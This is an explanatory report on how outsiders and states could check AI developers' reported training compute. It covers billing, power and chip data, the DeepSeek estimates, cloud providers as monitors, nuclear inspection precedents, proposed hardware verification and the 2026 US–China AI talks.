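| Power use and satellite images | Anyone for images, authorities and utilities for meter readings | Often a factor of ten or more | Which model the chips trained, if any |
| Staff reports | Authorities, auditors or anyone an employee trusts | Depends on what the employee knows | Anything the employee did not see |

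Only the developer's logs can show exactly how much compute each stage took, and rivals won't normally see them. Even an auditor may receive only averages, because a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every half hour and its full logs are unwieldy. If two jobs share a chip, current tools can't measure each job's use separately.

A compute provider's bill could expose the false report of 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP if the developer had rented its chips. The bill would show 16,000 chips for 65 days, and the developer would have to explain the 80% of the chip time that its report left out. If the developer said it had used that time to serve customers, the provider could check whether the chips formed one tightly connected cluster, which a large training run needs, whereas companies can serve customers from smaller clusters in different places. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish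 from serving customers, because much of it also consists of generating text.

Chip sales indicate which companies could have trained a large model. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPU AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, that many H100s could in theory perform 3.6 × 10^25 operations in 12.5 hours. Sales data can therefore rule out a company that has very few chips and rents none, but provide almost no information about a particular model from a company with hundreds of thousands of chips.

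Electricity use also doesn't show whether chips are training a model or serving customers. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's power draw by multiplying the power of each chip by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads. By this formula, a cluster of 16,000 H100s, which use 700 watts each, would draw about 22 megawatts. A meter reading near that level would suggest only that the chips were busy. Satellite images can help to find undeclared data centres, whereas the other checks begin with a known site or company.

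Even knowing a company's total research compute isn't enough to work out how much one model took. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The shares at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3% over roughly the following year. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. An outsider who attributed all the spending to the released models would overstate their training cost by a factor of about 4 to 10.

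Staff are the best source on intent. An engineer may know that a manager told the team to leave reinforcement learning out of the compute total, which no meter reading could show. EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues suggest secure channels for employees of both developers and cloud companies. But an employee may have a grudge, or be mistaken about a project they saw only part of. A state authority can test the claim by demanding specific logs, while a rival who hears it from a former employee has little way to check it.

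Monitors can also estimate a model's training compute from its performance. Epoch AI does this when it knows little about a model's training, by comparing the model's scores on many tests with those of models whose compute is known. Rivals can do this as easily as governments can. Erben and colleagues propose investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. But this method can cast suspicion on developers that have become more efficient. DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3 70B with about half the compute, and many people suspected that DeepSeek had understated its costs.

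### How accurate outside estimates have been

The DeepSeek controversy is one of the few cases in which an outside estimate can be compared with a later disclosure. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first checked the company's account of V3. DeepSeek had reported using 2,048 chips for about 55 days. The model formula gave about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which implied utilisation of 23%. That is low, but plausible for a mixture-of-experts model, because the chips training it exchange a lot of data. Epoch AI found no evidence of under-reporting.

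DeepSeek had not yet said how much compute it took to turn V3 into R1 through reinforcement learning when Epoch AI estimated the cost at about $1 million. Epoch AI inferred the number of training steps and the typical answer length from charts in the R1 paper, and took the number of answers per step from DeepSeek's earlier work. It warned that this last number could easily be twice the true one.

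A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the chip time. DeepSeek used 512 chips for about 198 hours to train a first version, R1-Zero, and for about 80 hours to train R1. It used another 5,000 chip-hours to prepare data. The total is roughly 147,000 chip-hours, or about $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour, which matches the cost reported in Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China's Astonishing DeepSeek*.

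Epoch AI's estimate for this stage was therefore about 3.4 times too high. Its estimate for V3 and R1 together was only about 13% too high, because pre-training accounted for most of the cost and DeepSeek had already documented it. Both comparisons use DeepSeek's own figures, which no outsider has checked against its machines. They also cover cost and chip time rather than operations.

One case can't establish how accurate such estimates usually are, and DeepSeek had published far more detail than most leading developers do. Epoch AI's own error bands are a better guide. It aims for nine in ten of its "confident" estimates to be within a factor of 3 of the true value, with a factor of 10 for "likely" estimates and 31 for "speculative" ones. It rates its GPT-4 estimate as speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware. With a speculative estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP,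 the true value could be anywhere from about 10^24 to 9 × 10^26, a range too wide for a regulator to determine which legal threshold applies.

Share offerings have added some better evidence. Denain and Wu relied on documents that MiniMax and Z.ai published before selling shares, and hoped for similar data from larger developers. Anthropic's filing of October 2026 partly provided it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculated that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year went on training, research and internal use. But Anthropic described its compute as "a single, shared resource" and did not explain how it divides costs between training, research and serving customers, so anyone estimating the compute used to train one Claude model would still have to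 guess that model's share of the total.

### Compute providers as monitors

A compute provider sees more of a rented training run than any other outsider. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers could probably recognise a large training run and estimate its size from data they already collect for billing and technical support. They want providers to keep records, verify customers' reports and, in some cases, cut off customers that break the rules.

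But the provider is rarely neutral. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). If a regulator fines the developer, a provider loses money as an investor but may gain as a competitor. As a supplier, it also wants to keep the developer's business. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals by stated value will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered the capacity. A supplier with a tenth of that business would risk losing about $10 billion a year if it offended Anthropic.

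The customer might not be able to leave immediately. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of the spending disclosed in an earlier prospectus, or would have to pay it regardless of use. Such commitments might make a provider more willing to report a violation during a contract, though not when the contract is up for renewal.

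A simple safeguard would be to require every provider to send the state authority the same records for each customer above a certain size, showing how many chips the customer used, for how long and how they were connected. Officials or auditors would then compare these records with the developers' reports. A provider could still falsify its records, but it could no longer protect a customer by staying silent or hurt a competitor with a vague accusation. The power to cut off customers should stay with the state, because a provider could use it to stop a rival's training run.

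Cloud providers also see only part of a developer's work. A developer can split its training among several providers so that none sees the total, and a company such as Google can train models in its own data centres. Heim and colleagues would treat such internal use like a customer's, so that owning the chips would not exempt a developer. The problem is likely to grow. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that Anthropic intended to set up its own data centres. An authority could still consult the chip supplier and the electricity company, but they know much less than a cloud provider about what the chips are doing.

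### Customer privacy and reporting duties

Customers have good reasons to object to a provider inspecting their work. Their code and data may contain trade secrets or personal information, and the provider may sell a competing model. Billing data and hardware records avoid most of these problems because they show the size and type of a job without its contents. However, a rival could still infer from a sudden increase in chip use that a new model was on its way. The authority should therefore receive the records directly and keep them from other developers and from the provider's own AI teams.

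Heim and colleagues write that providers currently need access to a customer's code and data to confirm what data it trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. Further research into "confidential computing", which protects data while chips process it, might let customers prove such facts without revealing the rest of their code and data.

Rules that require cloud providers to identify their customers resemble banks' anti-money-laundering checks. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. This did not apply to American customers, although most of the largest developers were American. The order also required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. The 16,000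 chips in the example would have been well below that threshold. Epoch AI describes the order as "now-defunct", so it can't be used to check compute today.

Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether the EU's AI Act gave authorities access to cloud companies' data or let them require those companies to check their customers. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so even a clear European rule would need other countries' cooperation. Checks between rival states would need inspections or special hardware.

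In the meantime, Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer voluntarily ask its provider for usage data to prove its report is accurate. This would help an honest developer answer a rival's accusation quickly, and it avoids most privacy objections because the developer consents. Developers with something to hide would not ask. If most honest developers did, an authority would have a reason to look first at those that did not, though some might hold back only because their provider is a competitor.

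## Checking compute between rival states

A government can order its own cloud companies to hand over usage records, but not a rival state's. If the United States and China agreed to limit training compute, each would need another way to check that the other was complying. They could inspect each other (peer monitoring) or let an international agency inspect them both (central monitoring).

Rival states have strong reasons to look for each other's violations, but they may also want to steal secrets during an inspection or make unfair accusations. An international agency has less to gain from either, though it relies on its members for money, staff and permission to enter. Brazil and Argentina have combined inspections of each other's nuclear sites with international inspections since the 1990s.

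### Brazil and Argentina

In the 1970s and 1980s Brazil and Argentina secretly developed ways to enrich uranium, which can fuel a reactor or, if enriched further, a bomb. In 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and founded a joint agency, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). ABACC sends inspectors from each country to check sites in the other. Most of the inspectors normally work in their own country's nuclear institutions, so they know the technology well.

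A second agreement that year brought in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Its inspectors visit the same sites, often together with ABACC's, but the IAEA must reach its own conclusions. The inspectors weigh and sample uranium to verify the operator's records, review camera footage, and check seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

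ABACC and the IAEA each make up for a weakness in the other. ABACC gives each country's own experts access to the plants that worry them most. But two neighbours who both wanted bombs could agree to overlook each other's violations, like the borrowers in Stiglitz's model, so other countries have more reason to trust the IAEA than ABACC. A second set of measurements also makes it harder for either country to accuse the other falsely.

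Secrecy can be a problem even when a state accepts inspections. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see all of the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant because it wanted to protect their design. Brazil and the IAEA took months to agree on how to inspect the plant with the centrifuges partly hidden.

ABACC is an encouraging precedent, but the United States and China would find it much harder to copy. Brazil and Argentina had largely made peace before they began inspections, and their presidents toured each other's once-secret enrichment plants in the late 1980s. ABACC has never reported that either country diverted nuclear material, probably because neither did, so its record doesn't show how well it would detect a diversion. Compute is also harder to check than uranium, because inspectors can weigh uranium again a year later, but once a training run ends they can examine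 only the records and the model.

### Chips, attached devices and people

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the problem into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that each state used its declared chips as it said, and that it has no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. The table summarises the six methods it describes.

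| Method | What it could detect | Who must trust whom | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | False reports of what a chip did, with the smallest margin of error | Both states must trust the chip's designer and manufacturer | Some security features are common, but treaty use needs more research |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips that doesn't fit the declared work | Both must trust the tap after examining it | No version proven against a determined state |
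| Sensors, such as power meters | Chip activity that the declared work doesn't explain | Both must trust the sensors and the computers that analyse the readings | Meters exist, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything an employee knows, including hidden sites | Employees must trust the programme to protect them | Nearly ready, effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in what staff say about their work | Inspectors must judge who is lying | Nearly ready, effectiveness unclear |
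| Intelligence agencies | Any violation, including hidden sites | Other countries must trust the accuser's evidence | In use for other purposes, effectiveness unclear |

A chip could be designed to log its own work and release the log only for confidential analysis. But China would worry that an American-made chip contained a back door, and the United States would worry that a Chinese-made chip kept false logs. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning a finished chip to check whether it matches its published design, but they list this among the problems researchers still have to solve.

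*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares several ways for a chip to count its own operations. One proposal spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each holds an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and the chip needs a new licence when it runs out. The blocks would take up less than 1% of the area of an Nvidia H100. The H100 already has counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a state that wants to cheat.

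Attached devices avoid part of the trust problem because the two states could design and examine them together. A network tap intercepts the data that chips exchange, and chips exchange a lot of data during large training runs. Some versions could go into existing data centres, though the strongest would need new hardware around the chips. Sensors are simpler but less precise. If a power meter can be wrong by 5%, a state with 20 equal clusters could hide a whole cluster's worth of work by spreading it across all of them. This assumes that developers can train one model across many sites without losing much efficiency.

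Meters and taps in declared data centres can't detect undeclared ones. People who know about a hidden site might report it, depending on how many they are and how loyal they are. If 200 people know about a hidden training run and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people it is 18%, and a government would choose those 20 for their loyalty. Whistleblowers in an authoritarian state would also risk far more than losing their jobs.

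Baker and colleagues believe that a full version of any of the six methods could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would cover each other's weaknesses. But they write that states could probably get around the chip features and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. So the methods might eventually work that well, but an agreement signed today would have to rely mainly on people, helped by satellite images and other public information.

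### A data centre both sides trust

Rival states face a trade-off in any inspection, because the openness that proves compliance also exposes secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a way to reduce this conflict. Each state would install simple checking devices in its own data centres, and the two states would together build another data centre that both had examined and could trust. This shared data centre would run checks on confidential material and reveal only the results.

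A simple version might work like this:

1. While a data centre is running, the devices record short digital fingerprints of its work. A fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the code or data, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them later.
2. The inspecting state picks some segments of the work at random.
3. The inspected state sends the code and data for those segments to the trusted data centre in encrypted form.
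4. The trusted data centre repeats the calculations, compares the fingerprints and reports only whether they match.

If a state divides a training run's records into 10,000 segments and falsifies 500, rerunning 50 random segments would catch at least one false segment about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95^50). This takes only 0.5% of the run's computation, so if the run used 16,000 chips, 80 similar chips could do the check in the time the original run took. Sampling is much less effective against small violations. If only five segments were false, the same 50 checks would have about a 2.5% chance of finding one.

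The rerun confirms what the state declared, but doesn't show that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors would still have to compare the declared work with the chips' total capacity, as they would when checking a developer's own compute report.

This design spares each state from having to trust the other's data centres, but it requires both to trust the shared one completely. A back door in it could expose both countries' most valuable secrets. The states would also disagree over who may see the checking software. An inspecting state would want to keep safety tests secret so that its rival couldn't train a model to pass them, while the inspected state would want to read any program that accessed its model.

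The shared data centre is still a proposal. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, such as that militaries will run secret work on the same kinds of systems, so an easier case might need less effort. They expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to check.

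### How long the hardware would take

Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed. For instance, there is no working prototype for counting operations on the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop this feature, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have it. If the companies had started in April 2026, when the paper appeared, the feature would be widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034.

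Attached devices could arrive sooner because they don't require a new generation of chips, which is probably why Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. Both forecasts depend on funding, and neither is based on a completed project.

A delay could also make the task harder. A few companies still dominate advanced chipmaking, so governments could require a new feature by regulating those companies. Ansari expects this opportunity to shrink. China is already building up its own chip industry, and features in American chips would not help anyone monitor a data centre full of Chinese ones.

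Ansari also argues for a more modest standard of security. Engineers could make a device that shows when somebody has tried to break into it, as a seal on a uranium container does, instead of one that no government could ever break into. This standard is sensible if the other state is willing to respond to signs of tampering.

### False alarms

All of these methods will sometimes raise an alarm about a state that has kept the agreement. A power meter alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection makes such mistakes. Software that classifies computing jobs by their use of power, networks and chips has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on disguised jobs. Even a rerun in a trusted data centre can produce false alarms, because chips don't always give exactly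 the same result when they repeat a calculation.

Suppose inspectors check 200 data centres every month with a false-positive rate of 1%. They would raise about 24 false alarms a year. If there was also one real violation, and they had a 90% chance of catching it, fewer than 4% of their alarms would be right.

False alarms would hurt innocent states and also weaken the inspections. After two dozen alarms with harmless explanations, a state that really has cheated can dismiss the next one as another equipment fault, and other governments will have little reason to disbelieve it. A cheater could also cause false alarms deliberately by running unusual but legal jobs and then inviting in inspectors, who would find no violation.

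To avoid this, inspectors could treat the first alarm as a confidential question and run a second, different check before accusing anyone. If the second check confirmed 1% of false alarms and 90% of true ones, inspectors would confirm a false alarm about once every four years. They would catch the real violation 81% of the time, and about 77% of confirmed alarms would be right. The second check is useful only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, as is also true when an auditor checks a rival developer's accusation.

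States could measure these error rates before relying on the equipment. In a pilot, each state could run a mix of permitted and mock forbidden jobs in its own data centres without telling the inspectors which was which. Baker and colleagues recommend pilots and adversarial tests of this general kind. If both governments had accepted the measured rates in advance, a state that cheated would find it harder to blame the equipment later.

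### Spying, accusations and control over chips

Inspectors can be spies. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that American intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for espionage in the 1990s. Central monitoring by an international body therefore does not solve the problem if the body borrows staff and equipment from its most powerful members. Automated checks that release only a yes or no would reveal less to a spy. Harack and colleagues also recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors have no reason to enter a military base.

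Iraq's later history is a better argument for an international agency. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the UN Security Council that its inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States, which had accused Iraq of doing so, invaded that month, and American investigators later concluded that the programme had ended in 1991. The agency was right but could not stop a powerful state from acting on its own accusation.

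A state might accuse its rival of a secret training run to justify breaking the compute limit or tightening its own chip export controls. The accusation could also be sincere. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American AI laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His claim about Chinese models may be accurate, but it also serves American interests in the competition, so China would want to see the evidence.

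A state could also make unreasonable demands for access. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define refusing to cooperate as a violation. Inspectors would then no longer have to prove what the other side is hiding, but a state would also look guilty for refusing a demand that was only a pretext for spying. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a sudden inspection of another member, but the convention's executive council can block it by a three-quarters vote. No member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so this safeguard remains untested.

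Devices that can stop chips as well as monitor them are the most dangerous. If a chip needs a new licence whenever its allowance runs out, whoever issues licences could shut down a rival's data centres during a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would work well for orders to stop a chip, but if a licence to keep running needed the same approvals, any one party could cause a shutdown by withholding its approval. A treaty that only needs monitoring would be safer with devices that can't switch anything off.

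Governments could also use a system that logs all computing to monitor their own dissidents or domestic competitors. Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse lie-detection technology used in interviews. Limiting checks to very large clusters would protect most users, as long as nobody later lowered the size at which checks apply.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In September the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the dialogue, and neither mentions inspections or limits on compute.

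Bessent gave a fuller agenda on 10 November, when he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what these would be or how they would apply.

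Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring it would be difficult, since the agreement is close to the rules on weapons that Harack and colleagues consider among the hardest to verify.

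As of early December 2026, neither government had publicly put compute verification on the agenda. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States deliberately kept chip export controls out of the September discussions. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that China's official account of the meeting did not mention AI chips. So far, the United States has tried to withhold compute from China, which makes it harder to discuss compute as something both should measure.

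The chip dispute could also be the basis for a deal. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could replace some export bans with checks on how buyers use the chips. China would get better hardware in return for accepting monitoring. But Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it may already buy under licence, because it is trying to develop its own. If he is right, access to slightly better American chips may not be worth much to China, especially if they come with a monitoring device.

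Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even for the incident channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which ones to pass on.

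An international agency looks even less likely than mutual inspection for now. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while he described the guardrails as something he and Xi would do together. A purely bilateral system would suit that preference, but other countries would have to rely on two governments that might both want to overlook violations.

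Researchers have gone further than the governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), published on 24 November with Chinese and Western co-authors, examined how the two countries could verify shared AI safety commitments. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint pilot in one small data centre on each side would be a more realistic request for such a meeting than a treaty, because it would let both governments test the verification equipment without limiting what they train.
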